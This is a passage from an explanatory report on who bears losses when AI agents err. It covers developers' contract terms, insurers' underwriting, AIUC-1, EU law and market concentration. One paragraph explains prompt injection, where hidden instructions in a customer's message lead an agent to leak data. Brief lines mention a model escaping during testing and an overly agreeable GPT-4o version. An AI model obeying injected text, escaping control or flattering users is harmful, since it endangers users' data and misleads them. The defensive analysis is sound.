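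Insurers currently offer nothing on the necessary scale. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout suggests the government could cover losses above a certain level, as it has done for nuclear accidents and terrorism. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

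Insurers would also have to price disasters that have never happened. Trout answers with an example from the 1970s, when nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report estimated once in every 20,000, and the insurers turned out to be much closer. But reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers will not be able to assess catastrophic AI risk until independent verifiers can do it for them. If so, compulsory insurance would depend on the same verifiers that the Institute for Law & AI wants it to replace.

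### How Trout can support both routes

Trout also co-wrote the opinion piece arguing that AI vendors need insurance to win business customers. His two positions are consistent because they concern different losses. Business customers care about errors that cost them money but often can't tell which products make fewer of them. An insurer that has tested a product and will pay for its failures can help them choose, and Trout lists this among the few things insurers do well for product accidents. Customers have much less reason to pay to protect third parties, so he would use a mandate for catastrophes that hurt them.

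His framework still implies that customers' insurers would mostly help buyers get the reliability they already wanted. These insurers would have little reason to make a developer prepare for a disaster that its customers would never have to pay for.

The strongest reason to expect pressure from customers' insurers is that many third-party harms do cost customers money. If the retailer's agent defames a competitor or leaks somebody's medical details, the victim can sue the retailer, whose insurer may have to pay. An insurer with many such customers might also care about harms that no single customer would pay to prevent. Trout and colleagues compare this with fire insurance in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where homeowners didn't bear the full cost when their fires spread. An insurer that covered a whole neighbourhood did, so it encouraged people to build in brick. An insurer whose customers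 all use one model could likewise gain from a fix that none of them would pay for alone. But this reasoning covers only harms that lead to claims against those customers, which excludes harm from a model that escapes during testing or from a criminal who buys access directly from the developer.

Customers' insurers do have the advantage of not needing a new law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. Trout's mandate would require legislators to go further and make developers buy insurance as well, whereas the retailer's insurer could ask the retailer about its model at the next renewal.

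## Who bears the loss under developers' contracts

The retailer's insurer can ask about the model, but the developer has a financial reason to care only if the model's mistakes cost the developer money, which depends largely on its contracts. Frontier developers' published standard terms for business customers leave nearly all losses with the customer. The main exception is copyright claims, which several developers began to cover in 2023.

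A large company may get better terms. Anthropic, for example, accepts amendments that both sides sign. Outsiders rarely see such deals. An application vendor that signs up online gets the published terms.

### What the published terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement agree on most points. The terms of Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, also agree with them on most points, judging by extracts published by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

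| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | No promise | No promise, but the service must match its documentation | No promise |
| Most the developer pays for ordinary claims | Customer's fees for the past 12 months | Customer's fees for the past 12 months | Customer's fees for the past 12 months |
| Copyright claims against the customer | Developer pays, with no cap | Developer pays, with no cap | Developer pays, for listed services |
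| Claims against the developer that the customer must pay | Those about the customer's data or prohibited uses | Those about the customer's application, content or breach of the terms | Those about the customer's application |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for new terms | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a service or an important function |

Anthropic requires customers who use its model, Claude, to decide where a human should check the output and to warn their own users that factual statements in it may be false. If the retailer's vendor had built its agent on Claude, it would have accepted in advance that the agent might be wrong about refunds.

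OpenAI's promise to match its documentation would help the vendor only if the documentation covered invented store policies, for example by giving a maximum error rate. OpenAI doesn't promise to correct defects, and it holds customers solely responsible for judging whether the output suits their purpose. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, customers are also responsible for what the ready-made agents it sells do and buy on their behalf.

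Anthropic and OpenAI also refuse to pay for indirect losses, such as the profits a retailer loses when annoyed customers shop elsewhere. OpenAI waives its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but Anthropic lists no such exception and applies its cap as far as the law allows.

OpenAI has kept its liability cap through several rewrites of the agreement. An earlier version, *Business Terms*, limited claims to twelve months' fees. ConductAtlas reports that the version dated January 2026 has the same limit and excludes indirect losses.

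Caps like these are normal in the industry. In March 2025 the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford University's CodeX centre reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, and only 17% of contracts promised that the product would match its documentation. OpenAI offers both protections, which is more than most AI vendors do.

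OpenAI's contract also requires more of vendors than Anthropic's does. Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's agent built on OpenAI's model, the agent falsely tells shoppers that a rival store sells counterfeits, and the rival sues OpenAI. The vendor would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the claim concerns the vendor's application. OpenAI exempts indemnities from the twelve-month cap, so the vendor's liability would be unlimited. The vendor can therefore bear OpenAI's loss even when the model caused the false statement.

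OpenAI's agreement protects customers better against poor security than against bad answers. If OpenAI breaks its promises about security measures, the exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, but the cap on liability still does. Customers can ask once a year for the latest report by an independent security auditor, and can end the agreement if OpenAI materially weakens its security. They have no similar right to see how often a model invents facts, or to end the agreement because a new version does so more often.

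A customer's rights when the model changes are also weak. In the correlated version of the retailer's loss, an update caused thousands of agents to make false promises. OpenAI has to notify customers only if an update materially reduces functionality, and an update that makes an agent too generous might not qualify. A customer who is notified has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. Anthropic's main terms do not require it to notify customers of changes in a model's behaviour. ConductAtlas reports that Google gives twelve months' notice, which would help a vendor whose service was about to close, but not one whose model had changed.

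### Who pays for the retailer's refunds

Suppose the vendor built the retailer's agent on Claude. The vendor has 50 retail customers, and each pays it $90,000 a year. The vendor pays Anthropic $20,000 a year per customer to use the model, or $1 million a year in all.

If one retailer's agent makes an error that causes the $600,000 loss, the retailer again bears $100,000 and its insurer $500,000. The insurer takes over only the retailer's capped claim through subrogation, so it can recover at most $90,000 from the vendor.

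The vendor could then try to recover its $90,000 from Anthropic. Anthropic's liability cap would not prevent this, because it is based on all the fees the vendor paid, which came to $1 million. But the vendor would have to show that Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic never promised accurate output. Anthropic could also argue that the refunds were lost revenue, which its contract excludes. The vendor would probably bear the loss, and the disclaimer would protect Anthropic more than the cap would.

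The cap matters when many agents fail together. If an update causes all 50 agents to make the same false promise and the refunds total $30 million, the vendor owes the retailers and their insurers $4.5 million (50 times the $90,000 cap). The table assumes that the vendor can pay and that the insurers receive the whole amount.

| Who bears the $30 million | If Anthropic owes nothing | If Anthropic owes the most it can |
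|---|---|---|
| Retailers | $5 million | $5 million |
| Retailers' insurers | $20.5 million | $20.5 million |
| Vendor | $4.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | $0 | $1 million |

Anthropic bears at most about 3% of the loss. The retailers' insurers lose $20.5 million whether or not the vendor recovers anything from Anthropic, because the vendor's own cap fixes what they can recover. They have no stake in the vendor's dispute with Anthropic unless the vendor runs out of money. That could well happen, since the $4.5 million the vendor would owe is everything the 50 retailers pay it in a year. If the vendor has its own liability insurer, that insurer would take over the claim against Anthropic and face the same disclaimer and cap as the vendor.

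Dealing directly with the developer wouldn't help the retailer. If it had built its own agent on Claude and paid Anthropic $20,000 a year, it could recover at most $20,000, and its insurer would bear at least $480,000 of the loss.

An insurer might try to avoid these contracts by suing the developer for negligence. The retailer never signed Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic's cap doesn't bind it. But Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software developers are hard to sue in the United States, because most liability outside contract concerns harm in the physical world. The refunds are a purely financial loss for the retailer.

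Someone physically injured by an AI system would have a better chance of recovering damages from its developer, and a contract's liability cap would not bind a person who never signed it. Hyperdimensional gives the example of Snap, which faced liability after car accidents involving a filter that displayed the user's speed. It expects courts to extend such liability to AI even if legislators do nothing. Developers would then have to pay for some injuries regardless of their contracts with customers.

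### How developers came to cover copyright claims

Developers have changed their standard terms in customers' favour at least once. After Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims, the rest of the industry quickly followed. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google among the companies that had made similar promises by the end of the year. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes Anthropic's announcement that from 1 January 2024 it would defend customers who bought Claude directly, and that those who used Claude through Amazon's cloud would get the same protection shortly afterwards.

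Copyright owners had already begun to sue developers over training data, and businesses feared claims over what the models produced. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* concluded that corporate legal teams were a key reason for Google's promise to indemnify customers. Trout and colleagues emphasise competition, because an offer to cover infringement claims showed confidence in a product and made it easier to buy.

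Google Cloud apparently offered its indemnities to reassure large companies' lawyers, but small customers with no bargaining power benefited too. Google told customers that they would receive the indemnities automatically, without amending their contracts.

Neither Synthedia nor Trout and colleagues describe insurers as playing any part in the first promises; smaller vendors bought their policies afterwards. Some insurers have since specialised in this area. Leung and colleagues found that Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC emphasise intellectual-property and technology-error claims in their public descriptions of AI cover.

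The largest companies may not need an insurer. According to Hyperdimensional, cloud companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses, and they often set aside their own money for this instead of buying a policy. When they do, no underwriter examines the product. The link between insurance and safeguards that Trout and colleagues describe therefore applies to the smaller vendors. At Microsoft and Google, pressure from customers' lawyers and competitors seems to have been enough without insurance.

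### What the copyright promises cover now

Anthropic covers claims about its training data and about the output of a customer's paid, authorised use. OpenAI covers claims about output for customers who build on its models or buy the enterprise version of ChatGPT. Google offers separate indemnities for training data and for output, and Google Cloud limits the cover to listed services and generally available versions of named models. OpenAI likewise excludes products it is still testing, as well as its Prompt-to-Voice feature, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

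Other exceptions could leave the retailer unprotected. Suppose its agent also writes product descriptions, and one of them copies a passage from a competitor's catalogue. Anthropic promises to defend its own customer, which is the vendor, so the retailer gets help only if the vendor has made it a similar promise. If the competitor sues the vendor, Anthropic can still refuse to pay to the extent that the claim arises from any of the following:

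- material that the vendor or the retailer fed into the model
- changes that the vendor made to the output
- the combination of Claude with technology from another company
- a use that the vendor should have known was infringing

The exception for combinations is awkward for application vendors, whose business is to combine a model with their own software. Anthropic's exception applies only "to the extent" that the combination gave rise to the claim, so the vendor could argue that the copied passage came from Claude alone. OpenAI's wording is harsher because it withdraws the indemnity for output if anybody used that output in combination with products or services from outside OpenAI.

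OpenAI also refuses to pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filters and safety features. This condition puts pressure on the customer rather than the developer. A deployer's insurer could easily require its policyholders to leave the developer's filters on too. That might prevent some claims, but the developer would not have to do anything new.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has extended its published indemnity beyond intellectual property in the three years since. Copyright probably suited them because they were already defending lawsuits over their training data, so defending customers against related claims added less to their costs. They could also reduce the risk for all customers at once by choosing different training data or filtering out copied text.

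Invented refunds are different because they depend partly on the store policies and instructions the vendor gave the agent. A developer that promised to pay for them would be insuring the vendor's work as well as its own. It could limit the promise to errors its model made despite clear instructions, but it would need a way to tell those errors from ones the vendor caused.

Where an indemnity applies, it replaces pressure from insurers. A developer that pays for its customers' copyright claims has a direct reason to prevent copying, whether or not any customer is insured. A customer's insurer has less reason to ask about copyright because it expects the developer to pay.

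Hyperdimensional proposes wider promises of this kind. AI systems would negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use, with compensation that depended on the risk, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits. A developer might offer a florist generous terms but accept much less of the risk for a hospital. The riskiest deployers would therefore bear most of their own losses, so their insurers would still have good reason to ask which model they used. The scheme is not meant to cover catastrophes.

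### What the US government obtained

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, approved a special version of OpenAI's services agreement in April 2026. Comparing it with the agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025 shows what changes a very large buyer can get, which the public can rarely see.

Under this version, OpenAI gives up its right to make the customer pay for claims about the customer's applications. It accepts the federal procedure for contract disputes in place of private arbitration, and it must keep providing the service during a dispute. If it discontinues a service, it must refund fees for the unused part. It can no longer suspend an agency merely for breaking its usage policies, but it still can in a security emergency or when the law requires it.

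One change increases OpenAI's liability by removing the twelve-month cap for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, for fraud, and for anything else for which the law forbids a limit. OpenAI kept the cap for other losses, the disclaimer of accuracy, and the rule that the customer alone must judge whether output suits its purpose. If an agency's chatbot promised the public $600,000 in payments that no rule allowed, the agency would be in much the same position as the retailer.

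The government probably won these changes more because of its legal position than its size as a customer. Many of them refer to federal statutes or procurement rules that suppliers must accept. An agency generally cannot lawfully promise to cover a supplier's future losses without limit, so OpenAI would have had to drop that demand for any federal buyer. A private company that spent as much could not rely on the same rules.

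Insurers probably had no part in this either, because the federal government generally bears its own losses instead of buying liability insurance.

### What European law adds

EU law gives some buyers rights that they could not win by bargaining. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into AI systems. The documentation must allow these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits, although developers can still protect their trade secrets.

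An annex lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's permitted uses, the largest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test scores or error rates, and an insurer would need something like them to decide whether to charge a lower premium for one model than another. The right to the documentation belongs to the vendor, so the retailer, which only uses the finished agent, would have to ask the vendor for a copy to show its insurer.

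Article 25 imposes a stronger duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The provider of such a system must make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A developer that wanted to sell its model for these uses could not refuse such an agreement. But this duty has not yet taken effect, and it would not normally cover an agent that handles refunds. Neither article settles who pays when a model makes a costly mistake.

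Financial firms have stronger rights under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. When a bank relies on a technology supplier for an important function, their contract must include:

- measurable performance targets
- notice of developments that could seriously affect the service
- rights for the bank and its regulator to inspect and audit the supplier
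- a transition period if the contract ends

A bank that ran an important part of its business on Claude could not accept Anthropic's published terms, because they give the bank no right to inspect Anthropic. Anthropic would have to negotiate or lose the bank as a customer.

DORA also applies to insurers. An insurer that relied on a model to handle its own claims could demand an inspection of the developer, but it would have no such right when it underwrote the retailer, even if the retailer used the same model. DORA lets the parties to a contract set their own liability caps, and it deals mainly with outages and security, so a bank could not use it to make a developer pay for false answers.

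European supervisors can also oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical to the financial system. They can inspect the supplier, recommend changes and penalize it if it refuses to cooperate. If it ignores their recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. Some people hope insurers will impose a similar refusal of access, but the regulators' order has legal force.

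The supervisors' first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was therefore the only one of the three developers whose own business came under this oversight. If a European bank used Claude through Amazon's cloud, the supervisors' powers would apply to Amazon but not to Anthropic, which trained the model.

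## Whether insurers treat one model differently from another

When a model's mistake costs the retailer $600,000, the contracts leave the retailer's insurer with most of the bill. The insurer would gain if its customers used models that made fewer mistakes, and it could encourage this by charging customers less if they use better models or by refusing to cover the worse ones. No insurer is publicly known to do either with frontier developers' models. Underwriters mostly ask what a customer's AI system is allowed to do and who supervises it. Where specialist insurers are known to test AI, they test the finished application.

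### What underwriters ask

Trout and colleagues list questions that an underwriter might ask about an AI agent, such as whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it acts or only recommends, and how closely a person supervises it. The underwriter might also ask who manages AI risk at the company and how much that person knows, and might check the agent's filters, access permissions, test records and incident logs. The list doesn't include which developer's model the agent runs on. The closest item is where the training data came from, and a vendor that bought its model could answer that only for data it had added itself.

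Insurers have good reason to concentrate on how a business uses its AI agent. An agent that trades for a brokerage could cause far larger claims than one that summarises documents for a law firm, even if both run on the same model with the same safeguards.

An insurer that asks about the application can also find dangers that no choice of model would remove. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a customer's message. Leung and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who observed that an agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with outsiders. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks, so the only sure defence is to take away one of the three abilities. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar rule. An underwriter could see, without knowing anything about the model, that the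 retailer's agent breaks this rule, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and sends them replies and refunds.

In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the interviewer tells the insurance lawyer David Halbreich that underwriters now request model cards, evaluation results, records of bias tests and rules for human review. Developers commonly publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results, so a retailer could pass one on without asking the developer for anything new. The insurer would then be relying on the developer's own account of its product.

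Halbreich is concerned that a customer's answers may become warranties, which let the insurer refuse a claim if an answer turns out to be untrue. He advises companies to certify only what the person signing knows. A retailer that follows this advice will be wary of naming a model, because its vendor might switch models during the year.

The law firm Hunton found that some policies cover only a model named in the policy. The insurer then knows which models its customers use, which helps it track correlated losses. But the clause doesn't require the named model to be good, and it could even discourage improvement, because if the vendor replaced that model with a safer one, the policyholder might have no cover until the insurer agreed to the change.

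Underwriters may not yet see much reason to ask harder questions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### What the specialist insurers examine

Munich Re's aiSure depends most directly on how well an AI system works. According to Leung and colleagues, the policyholder promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re insures that promise. For example, a vendor might guarantee a retailer that its AI agent will answer 99% of questions about store policy correctly, and Munich Re would cover what the vendor owed the retailer if the agent fell short.

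Munich Re has to estimate how often a vendor's whole AI system, including the model, will fail. A vendor that switched to a more reliable model would have a good argument for a lower price, but it could make the same argument after adding a better filter. Munich Re doesn't publish loss figures for this insurance that would show which kind of improvement it rewards.

Armilla's liability policy expressly covers model errors and agent failures, so Armilla also loses money when a model performs badly. Armilla also sells warranties, which vendors use to reassure buyers, and uses public catalogues of AI security threats to help price those warranties. The public descriptions that Leung and colleagues collected cover what Armilla and Testudo pay for, but they don't show whether either company tests the model separately, tests only the application, or relies on the customer's controls.

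AIUC examines both the application and the controls of the company that sells it, but doesn't certify the underlying model separately. Its methods are the best documented of the four because it publishes AIUC-1, the standard its cover depends on.

### What AIUC-1 requires

Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial guide, divides the standard into data privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A vendor must pass an audit every year and new technical tests every quarter. AIUC runs the tests, and an outside firm audits the vendor's paperwork and procedures. Schellman was the first of these auditors. BSI offers a similar audit of a company's governance, policies and operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

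Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the technical tests include more than 5,000 simulated attacks. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* says that each simulation is based on a real incident and that the requirements depend on what the product does, so voice agents undergo tests designed for them.

A vendor can meet most of the known requirements by adding safeguards around the model. To deal with invented facts, AIUC-1 prescribes filters that check answers against source material, and citations that users can follow. The AI agent must also pass an independent test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists further duties, such as planning how to respond when false output costs customers a lot of money, and formally approving important changes to the system. The vendor could do all of this without speaking to Anthropic or OpenAI.

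A company that does not develop models could meet any of these requirements. Trout and colleagues state that AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream model providers. Three of them work for AIUC, so they are unlikely to understate its reach. Vendors must, however, have a process for vetting the companies that supply their models, covering data handling, personal information, security and compliance. They might fulfil this requirement by reading documents the developer already publishes, and CompliancePoint's summary does not mention how often the model makes mistakes.

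The section on society comes closest to developers' own safety work. It requires guardrails against using a product for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm. A vendor can again supply these itself, for instance by blocking requests unrelated to refunds.

The pass mark is the part of AIUC-1 most likely to affect a developer, but only if a vendor cannot reach it with filters alone.

The companies that have sought certification sell applications. Besides ElevenLabs, they include Intercom, whose agents answer customers' questions, and UiPath, an automation company that appears in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports certificates for Fieldguide, which makes agents for auditors, and BlackLine, which makes them for finance departments. None of these five is a frontier developer. AIUC-1 certifies a specific system or product, so OpenAI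 or Anthropic could apply for a ready-made agent that it sells, but the certificate would not cover other companies' agents built on the same model.

AIUC has defended this focus on individual products. It advised the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that reviews of high-risk AI should end with a conclusion about each deployment. This makes sense for a bank deciding whether to use a particular agent, but it also means that a developer whose model performs well in 50 certified products gets no certificate for the model itself.

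Standards can cover developers directly. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that promotes secure computing, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which tell auditors how to assess companies that develop and train models. An insurer could require its customers to use only models whose developers had passed such an audit. A developer would then have to agree to the audit to keep those customers.

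The way AIUC runs its standard also limits how far an insurer or buyer can rely on a certificate. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides what counts as the agent. AIUC writes the standard, tests the product, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad products. Zeltser advises buyers to check which versions of the model the audit covered, since a vague certificate may not apply to what they use.

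### What insurers publicly offer

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see which AI losses insurers say they will cover. Of the 26, fourteen were products or endorsements that name AI, six were older types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six were exclusions. The threats included invented answers, biased decisions, stolen data and fraud using faked video.

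This gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently judged whether each product expressly covered the threat, expressly excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no public position. They used AI models to find sources but made the final decisions themselves, and they settled disagreements by discussion, choosing the more cautious answer if doubt remained. They found 243 offers of cover, 127 unclear positions and 91 exclusions. For the other 969, about two-thirds of the total, they found no public position.

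The results describe the cover insurers advertise, not the terms of their signed policies. Many of the threats also overlap. Armilla and AIUC have sold this cover for less than two policy years, so no published claims show what they pay. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products offered cover for gradual decline in a model's accuracy. The incident records contained no such case, though gradual decline may go unreported because there is no single event to notice. Only three products covered fraud using faked video or audio, the most frequent recent threat.

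Insurers specialise by type of loss. Munich Re emphasises declining performance, Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market emphasise hallucinations, and Coalition, a cyber insurer, emphasises faked video and audio. Leung and colleagues did not compare developers, so their figures can't show whether any insurer prefers Claude to Google's Gemini.

Their most important finding for developers is that no product covered the losses that build up when a model shared by many businesses fails, although AIUC's policy, ordinary cyber policies and a policy for autonomous systems from the Apollo group were unclear on the threat. An insurer might still pay the retailer's own claim in full after a bad update, but be unable to pay the claims of 2,000 retailers.

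Leung and colleagues then tested this risk against six conditions that insurers commonly require. A shared failure is random enough, and because policyholders don't control the developer, having insurance can't make them careless about it. But the losses aren't independent of one another, they have no clear upper limit, and a premium high enough to cover them would put buyers off. An insurer also can't prevent the failure by offering the retailer a discount for taking more care, because the retailer doesn't control the developer.

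### Why correlated losses don't favour the safer model

Insurers already protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, some exclude large outages at model providers.

Coverage limits reduce the discount an insurer can offer for using a safer model. Suppose a bad model update would cost an insurer $500,000 per retailer. If a model has one such update every 100 years on average, the insurer should expect to pay $5,000 a year for each retailer that uses it. For a model that has one every 50 years, the insurer should expect to pay $10,000, so it could offer users of the safer model a discount of up to $5,000. Now suppose the insurer adds a $50,000 sublimit (a lower limit for one kind of loss) for model failures. The expected payments fall to $500 and $1,000, and the largest possible discount falls to $500.

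An exclusion removes the discount, because the insurer pays nothing for the excluded failure whichever model the retailer uses. If the policy still covers the vendor's mistakes, the insurer is better off when the model is at fault rather than the vendor.

To enforce such an exclusion, the insurer has to show that the model caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the agent's prompts on the model without the vendor's additions. Doing this for many claims could show which models fail most often. But they expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work, and an insurer that excludes model failures has little use for the test results once it has refused the claim.

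An insurer can also spread its risk by favouring customers who use different developers' models. Leung and colleagues expect more businesses to keep a second supplier, which they can do without a new law. A second supplier helps the insurer only if it can take over when the first fails.

Diversification can even lead an insurer to disfavor the safest model. Suppose an insurer must choose between two groups of 2,000 retailers. In the first group, every retailer uses the same model, which has a bad update once in 100 years. In the second, the retailers are divided equally among five models that fail independently, each twice as likely to fail as the first group's model. Each affected retailer again costs the insurer $500,000.

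| | One safer model | Five weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $20 million |
| Cost of one model failing | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Money the insurer holds in reserve | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Yearly cost of that reserve, at 5% | $50 million | $20 million |
| Total yearly cost per retailer | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The $400 million reserve is enough to pay claims if two of the five models fail in the same year. The chance that three or more fail in the same year is less than one in 10,000. The insurer can therefore charge the second group a third less, even though it expects to pay twice as much in claims.

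The same reasoning could lead insurers to penalise a developer for its success. If most of an insurer's customers chose the developer's model for its safety record, the insurer would have more to lose from a single failure and might offer discounts to users of other models.

Insurers could still favor a much safer model, because they prepare only for disasters above a certain likelihood, such as one in 250 years, and might hold no reserve against a model they believed would fail less often. But they have no long record from which to estimate such a rate. The five models also might not fail independently. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many developers' models, and if one of these caused the losses, spreading customers across developers would help much less.

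Leung and colleagues predict that insurers will next introduce explicit sublimits for correlated losses and exclusions for failures at model providers, while some industries may set up their own insurers. They think catastrophe bonds will take longer because nobody has agreed on what event should trigger payment. An outage or a withdrawn update is easy to observe but may not match policyholders' losses. Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a developer caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market.

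### Whether a test could tell models apart

Better tests might persuade insurers to rely less on limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues want premiums to depend on such tests, and also suggest that insurers reward customers who give testers deeper access.

Most of the differences that Trout and colleagues want insurers to price come from the application rather than the model. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates because they have different instructions, filters or reference documents. Insurers can use public benchmarks to compare models, but Trout and colleagues consider the benchmarks more useful for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular system.

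An insurer could isolate the effect of the model by running the same agent on two developers' models and asking both versions the same questions, but it would need many questions to measure rare errors. If an agent passed all of 5,000 independent tests, the insurer could be 95% confident only that it would fail less than about once in 1,700 such tests. To show with the same confidence that the agent invents a store policy less than once in 100,000 conversations, the insurer would need about 300,000 conversations without an error. Software could run and mark most of these, so the number isn't prohibitive. AIUC's simulations are deliberate attacks, so their results don't measure how often an agent will mislead an ordinary customer.

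An insurer that tests the current version of a model would also not learn how likely the developer is to release a bad update. OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o within a week, so a quarterly test could easily have missed it. To judge this risk, the insurer would need information that only the developer can provide: how it tests updates, how many customers receive them at once and how quickly it can reverse them. Gallagher Re found that insurers couldn't properly evaluate even the models themselves when releases were restricted, as with Mythos.

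Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on tests, but they don't name an insurer that charges less for one frontier developer's model than for another's. The existing discounts they cite come from other kinds of insurance, including cyber, nuclear and property.

The Google Cloud Risk Protection Program, which Leung and colleagues included among their 26 products, is the nearest example of insurers favouring one developer's customers. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re provide insurance bundled with Google's cloud service, and in May 2025 the programme added an AI endorsement that supplements Google's own promise to pay copyright claims. The insurers' public materials don't list the specific AI failures that the endorsement covers, and Leung and colleagues don't suggest that the insurers compared Google's models with anyone else's. A rival that lost customers to the programme could arrange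 similar insurance for its customers without making its model any safer.

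## Whether deployers can refuse, switch or act together

If an insurer started charging more to cover agents built on one developer's model, a deployer could pay the extra, stop using AI for that task, switch to another model, or join other customers in asking the developer to change. The deployer's bargaining power depends on how much the developer needs its business and how easily it can do without the developer.

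### How concentrated the market is

Three developers receive nearly all the money that businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in its yearly report on business AI, *2026* (2026), that Anthropic receives 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The findings draw on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to a Chinese news report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

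Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results:

55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is above 1,800. A year earlier the three shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which gives an index of 2,770, so the market has become more concentrated as Anthropic has grown.

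These shares are estimates, not sales records. According to *2025*, the previous edition of the Menlo report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), companies reported how much of their AI work each model did. Menlo then weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI use and checked the results against published finances.

Menlo has also invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 very large companies and found that OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models in January (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Each investor therefore found that a company it had invested in came first. Much of the difference between the surveys may arise because Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups, which buy heavily from Anthropic, and finished its survey at least seven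 months before Menlo began.

The corporate card company Ramp uses payment records instead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 44.8% of the US businesses using Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The Decoder points out that Ramp's index counts paying companies but doesn't measure how much they spend. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to Renascence, it sells Router, a tool for switching between models.

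| Source | Interest | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Investor in Anthropic | Estimated share of business spending on model access | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Investor in OpenAI | Share of very large companies' spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Employer sells a switching tool | Share of Ramp's business customers that pay each developer | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% |

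A deployer that dislikes all three developers can use an open-weight model, which its maker publishes for anyone to run. According to 岳, these models handled 19% of US businesses' tokens (the fragments of text that developers count to measure use) in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. But their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that at most 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI use them.

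Open-weight models would solve one of the insurer's problems, since a deployer that runs its own copy decides when to update it. But Chinese developers receive 89% of US businesses' spending on open-weight models, and a deployer that runs the model itself has no developer to sue or to ask for a fix. Wang and colleagues found that the share of very large companies that prefer closed models had risen steadily since March 2024, to over a third. The reasons included how quickly closed models improve, a shortage of AI staff and data security.

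### Why customers can switch in a concentrated market

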